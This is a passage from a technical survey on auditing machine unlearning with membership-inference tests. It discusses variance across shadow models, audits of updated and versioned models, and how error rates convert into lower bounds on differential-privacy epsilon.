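Sun and colleagues argue that membership tests learn from members and non-members, while an unlearned record may resemble neither, so an attack can fail and make the record look forgotten when it is not. They support this with an upper bound on the attack's error that grows with the mismatch, but a larger bound does not prove that the error is larger. Their own mixture can also misjudge a record that resembles neither group. If unlearning pushed the activation in the example down to −2, far beyond normal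 non-members, the best $\rho$ between 0 and 1 would be 1, and the damage would count as complete forgetting.

SMI has a more basic limitation for individual requests because it doesn't score single records, and its estimates stabilize only at around 200 records.

Other methods also avoid large numbers of shadow models. *TAPE* (2025) audits a deletion using only the unlearning process, by comparing the model's outputs before and after it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a related method, EMU, which trains a model on simulated differences of this kind to reconstruct attributes of the deleted data. If the reconstruction succeeds, the deletion has leaked private information.

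Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, base their audit on the idea of a "proof of ignorance". It needs no retrained model and no changes to the original training. They applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets and found that retraining and fine-tuning could remove the requested data, even when the data remained in the original dataset. Methods that undo the model's optimisation failed to remove the data and damaged the model. Fisher and Hessian methods also failed to remove it, including ones with a formal certificate. Certified methods may fail the audit because a deep network does not meet the assumptions the certificate depends on, or because the audit detects something the certificate does not cover.

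When a retrained model is available, an auditor can use a relative test. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes one from Google Research that checks whether the unlearned model's outputs are closer to those of the retrained model or the original. It passed correctly retrained models that an ordinary test for any difference rejected, for instance because their batch sizes differed. But closeness depends on the measure. In the worked case, the unlearned model's probability of 0.90 is closer to the original's 0.99, but its response of 2.25 is closer to the OUT model's 0.67. The Google test reduces this dependence by combining several measures of distance, and it compares whole samples of outputs rather than single records.

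### Why audits disagree about the same method

The audits described here reach conflicting verdicts on some widely used unlearning methods.

| Audit | Deletion | Fine-tuning on retained data | Fisher forgetting | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One class of CIFAR-100 | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| Sun and colleagues | 5% or 10% of CIFAR-100 | 60% to 67% removed | 33% to 40% removed | Not reported |
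| Ye and colleagues | Requests on six datasets | Effective | Failed | Not reported |
| Ribero | Simplified versions of the methods | Failed | Not reported | Failed |

The kind of deletion probably explains part of the difference. Once a whole class is deleted, a retrained model never predicts it, so a method that merely suppresses the class can appear to have removed it completely. When the deleted images are chosen at random, the model must lose what it learned from each one and still recognise similar images. The implementations also differ, and Ribero warns against using the Google results to rank methods. Until researchers run several audits on the same unlearned models, it will be hard to tell how much of a result is due to the method and how much to the audit.

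An owner could also make an audit easier to pass. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes an extra training step after unlearning that widens the gap between deleted and retained records, measured by comparing the original and unlearned models. A second step hides this gap from ordinary users, who could otherwise use it to work out what the owner deleted. Together, the two steps gave a nearly perfect audit signal with little leakage. But the owner creates that signal, so it may show only that the owner treated the deleted records differently, not that their influence is gone.

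In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a more general objection to judging a deletion by the finished model. Different datasets can produce the same model, so an owner might claim a successful deletion without changing the model at all. They conclude that an owner can prove only that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Logs such as those Abdullah X kept for replaying a training run could support such a claim. A low score for a single record cannot prove that the owner carried out a deletion, though a score can still reveal one that failed.

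## Why do some audits give unstable results after an update?

Two audits can disagree about the same deletion, and a single audit can give a different result when repeated with another shadow model. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues on a classifier updated with new data, one audit's AUC varied by almost 13 percentage points between repeats, while all the others varied by less than one point.

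### The dynamic-dataset experiment

In this recent-data deletion test, the team added 5,000 CINIC-10 images to the training data, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier, and then unlearned 500 of the new images, chosen at random. In their other CIFAR-10 tests, they trained the classifier on 30,000 images and kept 20,000 for shadow models. If they used the same split here, the update enlarged the training data by a sixth.

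The table compares the results with those of two tests without an update, in which the team also unlearned 500 random images. AUCs are given as percentages, so chance is 50, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Score | CIFAR-10, no update | CINIC-10, no update | CIFAR-10 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.94 ± 0.40 | 49.65 ± 0.28 | 50.00 ± 0.58 |
| Loss threshold | 63.22 ± 0.00 | 68.20 ± 0.00 | 81.16 ± 0.00 |
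| Loss threshold for each record | 60.52 ± 0.48 | 63.10 ± 0.23 | 81.96 ± 0.22 |
| LiRA, offline | 54.04 ± 0.54 | 58.72 ± 0.63 | 61.99 ± 0.68 |
| LiRA, online | 63.41 ± 0.45 | 68.51 ± 0.40 | 81.18 ± 0.37 |
| RMIA, offline | 64.29 ± 0.39 | 68.42 ± 0.23 | 85.98 ± 0.21 |
| RMIA, online | 64.06 ± 0.34 | 67.20 ± 0.20 | 87.28 ± 0.17 |
| IAM, offline | 67.03 ± 0.36 | 71.17 ± 0.28 | 88.35 ± 0.19 |
| IAM, online | 67.10 ± 0.34 | 71.04 ± 0.26 | 88.25 ± 0.16 |
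| Scaled difference | 55.26 ± 0.44 | 56.72 ± 0.24 | 69.27 ± 0.30 |
| UnLeak | 63.44 ± 0.46 | 63.79 ± 4.20 | 73.48 ± 12.83 |

Unlike the ordinary loss threshold, the version for each record uses a shadow model to set a separate cut-off for every image.

### Are online audits less stable after an update?

Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to the IN model, which only online audits use. They argue that the new data increase the difference between IN and OUT models, so offline audits are less affected and more stable. In support, they note that IAM's offline version slightly outperformed its online version and that UnLeak, an online audit, had high variance.

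Most of the other results do not fit this explanation. After the update, offline IAM beat online IAM by 0.10 points, which is less than either version's standard deviation. It was also ahead by 0.13 points on CINIC-10, where there had been no update. Online LiRA beat offline LiRA by 19 points after the update, and online RMIA beat offline RMIA by 1.3 points. For all three methods, the online version had the smaller standard deviation. Every online score except UnLeak also varied less after the update than it had on CIFAR-10 without one.

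A larger difference between IN and OUT models could even help an online audit by making their behaviour easier to tell apart. Online LiRA's lead over offline LiRA grew from 9 points without the update to 19 points with it, which is consistent with such a benefit. However, the experiment did not measure the difference between the models directly.

### Why UnLeak varies

UnLeak was unstable in some tests even without an update. The table gives its AUC after unlearning 500 random records and after unlearning a whole class.

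| Dataset | Random records | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.44 ± 0.46 | 76.89 ± 12.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.71 ± 0.50 | 98.07 ± 1.57 |
| CINIC-10 | 63.79 ± 4.20 | 63.26 ± 28.25 |
| Purchase | 59.58 ± 0.35 | 79.55 ± 17.12 |

A deleted class should be easy to detect because the retrained model never predicts it. IAM and RMIA had AUCs above 99 for whole classes on all four datasets. UnLeak's result on CINIC-10 means that some of its repeats did worse than chance. If a set of values lies between $a$ and $b$ and has mean $m$, its variance is at most $(m-a)(b-m)$. For AUCs between 50 and 100 with a mean of 63.26, the largest possible standard deviation is therefore

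$$\sqrt{(63.26-50)(100-63.26)} \approx 22$$

or about 23 with the usual correction for a sample of ten. The reported value is 28.25, so at least one repeat must have had an AUC below 50, which means that it tended to rank deleted records as more likely to be members than retained ones.

UnLeak could give unstable results after an update because its scoring rule is a classifier fitted to pairs of shadow models, whereas LiRA, RMIA and IAM use fixed formulas. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) choose the shadow models' deletions at random in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. Using another shadow model or choosing different deletions gives the classifier different examples, so it may learn a different rule.

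The choice of negative examples may add to the problem, though no experiment has tested this explanation. In the original design, the classifier learns to distinguish deleted records from records that neither model trained on. Wang and colleagues' audits had to distinguish deleted records from retained ones, which both models had trained on. If they kept the original negative examples, the classifier had to classify retained records without having been trained on any.

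Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported that UnLeak still worked when an owner added and deleted records at the same time, so an update does not always defeat it. The update in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have worsened an existing weakness, but a single experiment cannot separate the update's effect from those of the particular images and shadow models.

### Why the other AUCs rose

Nearly every score did much better after the update than without one. On CIFAR-10, even the loss threshold rose from 63 to 81. Because the loss threshold uses no shadow model, the rise must come at least partly from the audited models' behavior on the retained and deleted images.

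One likely cause is that the classifier generalised poorly to the new images. In the tests without an update, AUCs were higher when the classifier was less accurate on unseen records. Linear interpolation between IAM's results for CIFAR-100 (accuracy 72%, AUC 91) and CINIC-10 (accuracy 86%, AUC 71) gives an accuracy of about 74% for an AUC of 88. A classifier trained mostly on CIFAR-10 might well have that accuracy on unseen CINIC-10 images, since many of them come from ImageNet and differ in resolution, lighting and background. Wang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on the deleted images, so this explanation is unproved.

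The comparison may also have mixed two sources of images. All the deleted images came from CINIC-10, but neither the article nor its appendix states which retained images the audits scored. The notes to the team's code, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), name the script for this experiment but do not describe its images. If the retained group included the original CIFAR-10 images, a score could partly reflect which collection an image came from instead of whether it was a member. The same problem made BookMIA's comparison set invalid in Gulati and Wunder's audit.

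The possible size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a share $w$ of the retained images is old and the rest came with the update, the overall AUC is a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = w\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}}$ compares old retained images with the deleted ones, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}}$ compares new retained images with the deleted ones. With 30,000 old images and 4,500 new ones, $w$ is 0.87. Suppose, hypothetically, that IAM reached 71 on the new images, the same as its result on CINIC-10 without an update, and 91 on the old ones. The overall AUC would be about 88, close to what Wang and colleagues reported, even though the audit was no better than without an update at telling deleted images from retained ones of the same origin. Comparing the 500 deleted images only with the other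 4,500 from the same update would show whether the higher AUC came from this difference in origin.

Duplicates could have had the opposite effect. CINIC-10 contains all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images among its 270,000. If the team drew the new images from the whole collection without removing duplicates, about 11% would already have been among the 30,000 original training images. Deleting the second copy of an image leaves the first in the training data, so no score would separate it from a retained image. Even a perfect audit would then have an AUC of about 94. Wang and colleagues call the added images new, so they may have excluded duplicates.

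The AUC of 88 therefore shows only that the scores ranked this set of retained and deleted images well, not that updates generally make deletions easier to audit.

### Outdated shadow models

After an update, an auditor may still want to use shadow models trained on older data. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing a CIFAR-10 classifier with shadow models trained on CINIC-10, and a CINIC-10 classifier with shadow models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and CINIC-10 from 2018, so the second test resembles an audit with outdated shadow models after a dataset has grown. The table shows the change in AUC, in percentage points, relative to an audit with matching shadow data.

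| Score | CIFAR-10 classifier, CINIC-10 shadow data | Change | CINIC-10 classifier, CIFAR-10 shadow data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, offline | 53.85 ± 0.63 | −0.19 | 57.89 ± 0.20 | −0.83 |
| LiRA, online | 60.85 ± 0.49 | −2.56 | 67.64 ± 0.26 | −0.87 |
| RMIA, offline | 61.75 ± 0.33 | −2.54 | 67.89 ± 0.23 | −0.53 |
| RMIA, online | 62.17 ± 0.29 | −1.89 | 66.85 ± 0.19 | −0.35 |
| IAM, offline | 64.73 ± 0.31 | −2.30 | 70.76 ± 0.21 | −0.41 |
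| IAM, online | 64.78 ± 0.30 | −2.32 | 70.62 ± 0.23 | −0.42 |
| UnLeak | 62.72 ± 1.81 | −0.72 | 65.35 ± 1.47 | +1.56 |

Most losses were small, and those on the CINIC-10 classifier were under one point. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more varied training set partly makes up for the mismatch. The overlap between the two collections probably also helped, so an update from an unrelated source could do more harm.

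A small drop in AUC can remove the benefit of having a shadow model. The plain loss threshold has an AUC of 63.22 on the CIFAR-10 classifier and 68.20 on the CINIC-10 classifier, regardless of the shadow data. With mismatched shadow models, IAM was the only method in the table that still had a higher AUC than the loss threshold on either classifier.

Mismatched data also lowered UnLeak's standard deviation on the CINIC-10 classifier, from 4.20 to 1.47, and raised its average AUC. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the standard deviation rose from 0.46 to 1.81. Mismatched data therefore do not always make UnLeak less stable, which is further evidence that the change in data alone does not explain its results after the update.

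For partly removed records, the mismatch had little effect on IAM. The rank correlation between its online scores and the true scores fell from 0.480 to 0.469 on the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.647 to 0.641 on the CINIC-10 classifier. Online LiRA's correlation on the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 0.247 to 0.300, although its AUC fell. An auditor therefore can't assume that a mismatch affects both tasks the same way.

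The owner may also change the model's design later. Wang and colleagues audited a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, using shadow models of other designs. IAM's AUC stayed stable even with VGG-11 and VGG-16 shadow models, which were only about 50% accurate. LiRA was more sensitive, even to changes within one family of designs, and RMIA's performance dropped more than IAM's when the shadow model was a DenseNet.

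### What the reported deviation covers

A standard deviation measures only the variation that the experiment allowed. In Wang and colleagues' tests without an update, each result combines the ten random groups of deleted records with ten choices of shadow model. The notes in *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* recommend using a different shadow model for each trial, because a single one does not account for variance across shadow models.

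The figure after ± seems to reflect only the choice of shadow model. The loss threshold uses no shadow model, and its standard deviation is 0.00 in every test. Including differences between groups of deleted records would make that figure nonzero, since some groups contain easier images than others.

The random scores support this reading. When a score has nothing to do with membership, the AUC for $n$ deleted records and a much larger retained group has a standard deviation of about

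$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{12n}}$$

For 500 deleted records this is 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over ten groups reduces it to 0.41. The reported values for random scores were 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CINIC-10, and the value after the update was 0.58. All three are well below 1.3, so the team appears to have averaged over the groups first and then measured how much those averages varied between repeats.

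If the dynamic-dataset experiment followed the same procedure, its standard deviations cover the following sources of variation.

| Source of variation | Treatment in the experiment | Covered by the ± figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | A different one for each repeat | Yes |
| UnLeak's fitted classifier | Probably fitted again for each repeat | Probably |
| Choice of deleted records | Averaged over ten groups | No |
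| Training seed | One original model, and one retrained model for each group | No |
| Update batch | One batch of 5,000 images | No |

UnLeak's averaged results vary by 12.83 points. Averaging can't increase variation, so a single audit of one deletion varies by at least that much. IAM's ±0.16 is also too narrow a range for predicting its performance on another update. Jin and Ren found that forgetting depends on the new task, which is a reason to expect different results from a different batch.

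### How many runs an average needs

The standard error of an average measures how far it is likely to be from the value that endless repeats would give. For $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$. To bring it down to a target $e$, an auditor needs

$$n = \left(\frac{s}{e}\right)^2$$

runs. With UnLeak's standard deviation of 12.83, a standard error of 2 points needs $(12.83/2)^2$, or about 41 runs, and a standard error of 1 point needs about 165. A single run of online IAM already varies by less than that, as far as the shadow model is concerned.

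If UnLeak's result after the update comes from ten shadow models, its standard error is about 4.1 points. Assuming the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 64 to 83. This interval includes the average AUCs of the scaled difference and online LiRA, so the experiment does not show whether UnLeak's long-run average is better or worse than theirs.

The word "independent" matters in this calculation. If all 41 runs use different shadow models but the same audited model, they give a precise estimate for that model only. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* makes the same point about unlearning methods. Suppose a researcher trains $I$ models and runs the unlearning method $J$ times on each. The variance of the average result is

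$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to randomness in the unlearning. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term.

The paper measured both variances on image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. When UNSIR was used to unlearn whole classes, the variance of accuracy on the forget set averaged 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one trained model therefore gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 for one unlearning run on each of ten trained models. Even unlimited unlearning runs on one model would leave a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

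The number of models needed varies greatly between methods. The paper calculated how many trained models would give a 95% confidence interval 2 points wide for accuracy on the forget set. On average, UNSIR needed 184, Bad Teacher needed 12, and SSD needed 1,749, but LFSSD, a method related to SSD, needed only one. The SSD figure comes from a corrected version of its code, which raised the variance due to training from 0.1 to 455. The number of models needed also varied widely between classes and datasets.

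When training takes much more time than unlearning, repeated unlearning runs are still worthwhile. If $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one run of each, the best number of unlearning runs for each trained model is about

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

If the variances are equal and training takes 20 times as much compute, this gives four or five runs for each model. Training with several seeds is practical even for some language models, if only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-weight Llama model on the TOFU facts took about ten minutes.

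### Stable averages with unstable records

An audit can have a stable AUC and still give different results for individual records. Suppose an audit wrongly flags each of 500 deleted records with a probability of 20%, independently in every run. Each run flags about 100 records, and this number usually changes by less than 20 between runs. But only about 20 of the records flagged in one run are flagged again in the next.

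The Jaccard index measures such agreement as the number of records flagged by both runs divided by the number flagged by at least one.

In the example, the index is $20/180$, or 0.11. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) used this index to compare copies of the same attack that differed only in their random seeds. Every attack with randomness from shadow models flagged noticeably different members from one copy to the next, but the plain loss attack did not.

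Training more shadow models does not fully solve the problem. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* examined records that LiRA flagged at thresholds strict enough to produce no false positives. Each new run flagged records that earlier runs had missed, and the combined list showed no sign of levelling off. The paper also counted only records flagged on a minimum number of IN models, out of 128. Whatever the minimum, agreement between runs fell sharply as more runs were compared. Even the top-ranked records changed between runs with identical training settings.

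Language models show similar variation. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes an experiment with 128 models, each trained on a different random selection from about 16.8 million records. Each record was in the training data of about 64 models, so the experiment could measure how consistently an attack recognised it as a member. For some records, the result varied considerably from model to model.

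These studies tested membership attacks on models from which no data had been deleted, so they do not measure how often an unlearning audit's result for a record would change. They do show that a small standard deviation in AUC is not evidence that the result for one person's record is reliable.

### Auditing one deployed model

An auditor of a deployed model usually has only one release to examine, produced by one training run, one update and one deletion. The auditor can still train new shadow models and, with UnLeak, fit new classifiers, then average the results. For a single record, it makes sense to average the scores from several shadow models before applying a threshold, because this reduces the variation that comes from the audit itself.

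The auditor can't average over the deployed model's training seed or update batch. This doesn't matter for a claim about this particular release, because the auditor only has to judge its actual weights. But one release is too little evidence that the owner's unlearning method works in general, no matter how many shadow models the auditor trains.

Training randomness still matters when the auditor compares the release with correctly retrained models, because those models differ from each other. If the audit's results for them have standard deviation $s$ and the auditor has $R$ of them, the difference between one correct release and their average has a standard deviation of

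$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}$$

If results vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of $s = 3$ points, the difference between a release and the average of five reference models has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Adding more reference models can reduce this only to 3 points, so a release that differs from the average by 4 points could easily be correct. When the auditor has few reference models, null refits, which retrain without deleting the records, can help estimate $s$, provided that deletion does not itself change how much the results vary.

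An audit's AUC also varies more when the deletion request is small. At chance level, the formula for random scores gives the AUC a standard deviation of 1.3 points with 500 deleted records, 4.1 with 50, and about 13 with five. The last figure is as large as UnLeak's after the update. The auditor can train more shadow models but can't add records to the request, so for a small request an AUC near 50 is weak evidence that the deletion worked.

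An owner who repeats an unstable audit can also choose a convenient result. If the AUC varies by 13 points, one of several runs may come close to chance, and the owner could report only that one. The auditor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and publish all the results, including any below 50.

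## Which versions of the model does an auditor need?

If the owner didn't save a version of the audited model, an auditor can't replace it by training more shadow models. An owner who updates a model every week produces dozens of versions a year and has to decide which to keep before anyone asks for an audit.

### A mean as a toy model

Suppose a "model" is the mean of its training records. It starts with 100 records that total 1,000, so the mean is 10. The owner deletes one record and publishes the new mean, about 9.909. An auditor who knows how many records there were each time can recover the totals, 1,000 and 981, and subtract them to find that the deleted record was 19.

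Now suppose the owner adds ten records totalling 105 before publishing again. The new total is 1,086 over 109 records, and the auditor learns only the net change of 86. The deleted value would be 19 if the new records total 105, or 5 if they total 91. If the auditor expects new records to average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the best guess for the deleted value is $100 - 86 = 14$, with a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$, so most values in the dataset are plausible.

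This is why a mixed release hides a deletion. The auditor could recover the 19 from the mean calculated after the deletion but before the additions, or by subtracting the ten new records if the owner disclosed them. Such a subtraction doesn't work for a neural network, because the effects of an update and a deletion interact, so the two-by-two design uses trained control models instead.

An auditor can't always prove a deletion, even with two adjacent versions of the model. Suppose the model is the mean of the records, and that mean is 10. If the deleted record also had the value 10, the mean would stay the same, and an owner who deleted nothing would publish the same number. Thudi and colleagues make the same point about neural networks.

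### Attacks that compare versions

Privacy researchers studied how to compare model versions before auditors did. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the membership game to models that receive updates. A learner trains a model and then updates it $k$ times, each time with a new set of records. The challenger picks one update at random and flips a coin to choose between giving the attacker a record from that update and giving it a fresh record. The attacker can query every version and must guess whether the record was in an update. In a harder form of the game, it must also guess which update. Random guessing succeeds with probability $1/2$ in the basic game and $1/(2k)$ in the harder one.

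An attacker could run an ordinary membership test on each version and combine the yes-or-no answers. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this is no more accurate than using the answer for the new version alone. The benefit of having the old version comes from numerical scores, which they combine as a difference or a ratio. With the loss as the score,

$$\text{difference} = L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{new}} + c}{L_{\text{old}} + c}$$

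where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by a number near zero. The two can rank records differently. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 on one record and from 0.4 to 0.1 on another, the difference gives stronger evidence of membership for the former, and the ratio for the latter. Neither was better on every dataset.

The largest improvement came on Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), a collection of small grey images of clothing. The team trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images and updated it with ten more. The best attack using only the new version was 52% accurate, while the best attack using both versions reached 79%. With 320 new images, accuracy with both versions fell to 70% because each record made up a smaller share of the update. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the attacker set the threshold knowing that half of the records in a pool were members, though not which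 half.

When a model was updated several times, the team compared either its first and last versions or every adjacent pair. When each update trained on all the data collected so far, adjacent pairs worked better on CIFAR-10, but the first and last versions worked better on Purchase100, a set of shopping records. Adjacent pairs also show when a record arrived. With eight updates on CIFAR-10, the best attack identified the right update, or correctly found that there was none, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

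### Sudden and gradual changes in the data

Jagielski and colleagues also varied how much the new data differed from the old. In one test, the classifier told animals from vehicles, and the update brought in different kinds of each. The hard version replaced aeroplanes with cars and cats with birds, while the easy version replaced cars with trucks and cats with dogs. In the other test, the classes stayed the same but the images switched between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the switch to ImageNet was the hard version. The table gives the accuracy of the ratio score when 20%, 60% or 100% of the update came from the new distribution.

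| Change | 20% new | 60% new | 100% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different animals and vehicles, hard | 55.9% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Different animals and vehicles, easy | 68.5% | 58.1% | 56.2% |
| Different image source, hard | 71.8% | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Different image source, easy | 61.4% | 61.6% | 65.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, a drastic shift makes membership much easier to detect than a gradual one. The difference is clear only in the top row, and the main text more cautiously limits this finding to cases where the risk isn't already high. Every test used a single update, so "gradual" means that few of the update's records came from the new distribution, not that the data changed slowly over many rounds.

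The hard change of image source resembles the update in Wang and colleagues' dynamic-dataset experiment, where most scores performed unusually well. Jagielski and colleagues compared members and non-members from the same shifted distribution, so the accuracy they report can't come from telling old images from new ones.

They also adapted UnLeak, which was designed to detect deletions, to detect additions. On FMNIST, the difference and the ratio were always more accurate than UnLeak, sometimes by a small margin, even though they used one shadow model and UnLeak could use up to 30. The team thinks this is because setting a threshold on one number is easier than learning a rule from ten. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' tests, in which UnLeak's fitted classifier was unstable. But UnLeak works best on models that fit their training data much better than new data, and these models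 did not, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the scores would rank on deletions.

### Where the evidence of an insertion lies

*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) identifies which versions of a model contain evidence that a record was inserted. In the paper's game, $n$ records arrive in each of $T$ rounds. A coin flip decides whether a chosen record $z$, called a canary, replaces one of the records in round $\tau$. The owner publishes a version of the model after every round. The auditor knows $z$ and $\tau$ and must decide whether $z$ was inserted.

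They first solve the game for a mean, $m_t$, of all the records that have arrived by round $t$. The records follow a normal distribution with known mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best possible test uses the likelihood ratio (LR), which compares the probability of the published sequence with and without the insertion. Each probability is a product with one factor per round, and all but one of the factors cancel:

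$$\mathrm{LR} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, \text{inserted})}{p(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, \text{not inserted})} = \frac{p(m_\tau \mid m_{\tau-1}, \text{inserted})}{p(m_\tau \mid m_{\tau-1}, \text{not inserted})}$$

Before round $\tau$, the two probabilities are equal because the canary has not arrived. After round $\tau$, they are equal again because the new records have the same distribution in both cases and $m_{t-1}$ already contains any effect of the canary. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. All the evidence is therefore in the versions just before and just after the insertion.

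From those two versions the auditor can recover the mean of the records in round $\tau$ alone, $\bar x_\tau = \tau m_\tau - (\tau - 1)m_{\tau-1}$, much as the auditor in the toy model recovered the deleted value. If $y = \bar x_\tau - \mu$ and $d = z - \mu$, then

$$\log \mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{n}{n-1} + \frac{2nyd - ny^2 - d^2}{2(n-1)\sigma^2}$$

With $n = 10$, $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and a canary of 5, a round mean of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 3.7, which is how many times as likely that mean is with the canary as without it. If the round's mean is 0, the ratio is about 0.26, which favours the canary not having been inserted.

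With only the final version, the auditor has to find the trace of one record among $nT$ instead of $n$. The canary moves the final mean by $d/(nT)$, while the mean's standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, so the signal relative to the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. For the same canary, the normal distributions in the game give these detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Rounds | Versions before and after the insertion | Final version only |
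|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 22% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 3% |
| 100 | 22% | 1.5% |

In this game, the auditor's power depends on knowing the round in which the insertion happened, but not on which round it was or how the data changed in other rounds. An auditor who doesn't know it can compute the ratio for every round and take the largest, but each round adds a chance of a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1% per round, ten rounds give an overall rate of $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold and detects fewer insertions.

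To extend the test to neural networks, Michel and colleagues assume that the average gradient of a batch is roughly normally distributed. The test then measures whether the weights moved further than usual in the direction that training on the canary would push them. An auditor without access to the weights can instead use the difference or ratio between the canary's losses under the two versions.

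### When the evidence spreads to other versions

The isolation property requires that the canary affect exactly one step between versions and that each version depend on the past only through the version before it. Michel and colleagues name several ways this can fail.

If the owner reuses the record in later rounds, those rounds contain evidence too, and an auditor who knows which rounds they are can use it. For a mean with a copy of the canary inserted in each of several known rounds, the total log likelihood ratio is the sum of the log ratios for those rounds, so the auditor needs the versions from immediately before and after each one. But if the owner mixes unrecorded samples of old data into every update, the auditor doesn't know which pairs of versions to compare.

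Isolation also fails if the auditor can't obtain the version just before the insertion, if one release combines several updates, or if the optimiser uses past gradients to choose its next step. Many common optimisers do this, so a replay reference needs the same optimiser state if training is to continue.

### From error rates to a bound on ε

Michel and colleagues report their audit as a lower bound on the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy. Let $a$ be the test's false positive rate and $b$ its false negative rate. The test then answers "inserted" with probability $1 - b$ when the canary is present and $a$ when it is absent. If training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, these probabilities can't differ too much:

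$$1 - b \le e^{\varepsilon} a + \delta$$

The same limit applies to the answer "not inserted", so $1 - a \le e^{\varepsilon} b + \delta$. Solving both for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \max\left(\frac{1 - \delta - b}{a},\; \frac{1 - \delta - a}{b}\right)$$

If $\delta = 0$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.5$, the two fractions are 50 and 1.98, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. A developer who promised an $\varepsilon$ of 2 would have broken that promise. A low bound wouldn't prove that the developer had kept it, because the test may only have been weak.

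An auditor has to estimate the true error rates from repeated training runs, half with the canary and half without. To be safe, the auditor puts upper confidence limits for $a$ and $b$ into the formula. Suppose the test makes 10 false alarms in 1,000 runs and misses 500 canaries in another 1,000. At 98% overall confidence, using these limits lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 3.1. With the same observed error rates but only 100 runs of each kind, the bound is about 1.8.

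Jagielski and colleagues used a version of this conversion based on precision, the share of records flagged as members that are members. If half of the tested records are members and precision is $p$, then $\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. (The paper prints the bound without the logarithm.) When models were updated on new data alone, with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ between 0.12 and 1.09, they report lower bounds within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guarantee at several settings. When the update used all the data, every lower bound was zero.

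### The Fashion-MNIST audit

Michel and colleagues trained a simple Fashion-MNIST classifier with DP-SGD, a private training method that limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. They divided 2,500 training steps into two, five or ten phases, each with its own share of the data, and saved a version after every phase. The guaranteed $\varepsilon$ was 8, with $\delta = 0.0001$. They chose the image with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 real images as the canary. After 100 separate runs to choose candidate thresholds, they ran the game 1,900 times.

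The table shows results for five phases, with the canary inserted in the fifth. Each cell gives the AUC and the lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

| Test | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ = 1 | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ = 4 | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after, known phase | 0.535 / 0.06 | 0.595 / 0.30 | 0.623 / 0.49 |
| Weights of all versions, unknown phase | 0.537 / 0.02 | 0.592 / 0.31 | 0.608 / 0.41 |
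| Loss difference, known phase | 0.523 / 0.00 | 0.529 / 0.02 | 0.534 / 0.10 |
| LiRA on the final version | 0.515 / 0.00 | 0.501 / 0.00 | 0.509 / 0.00 |

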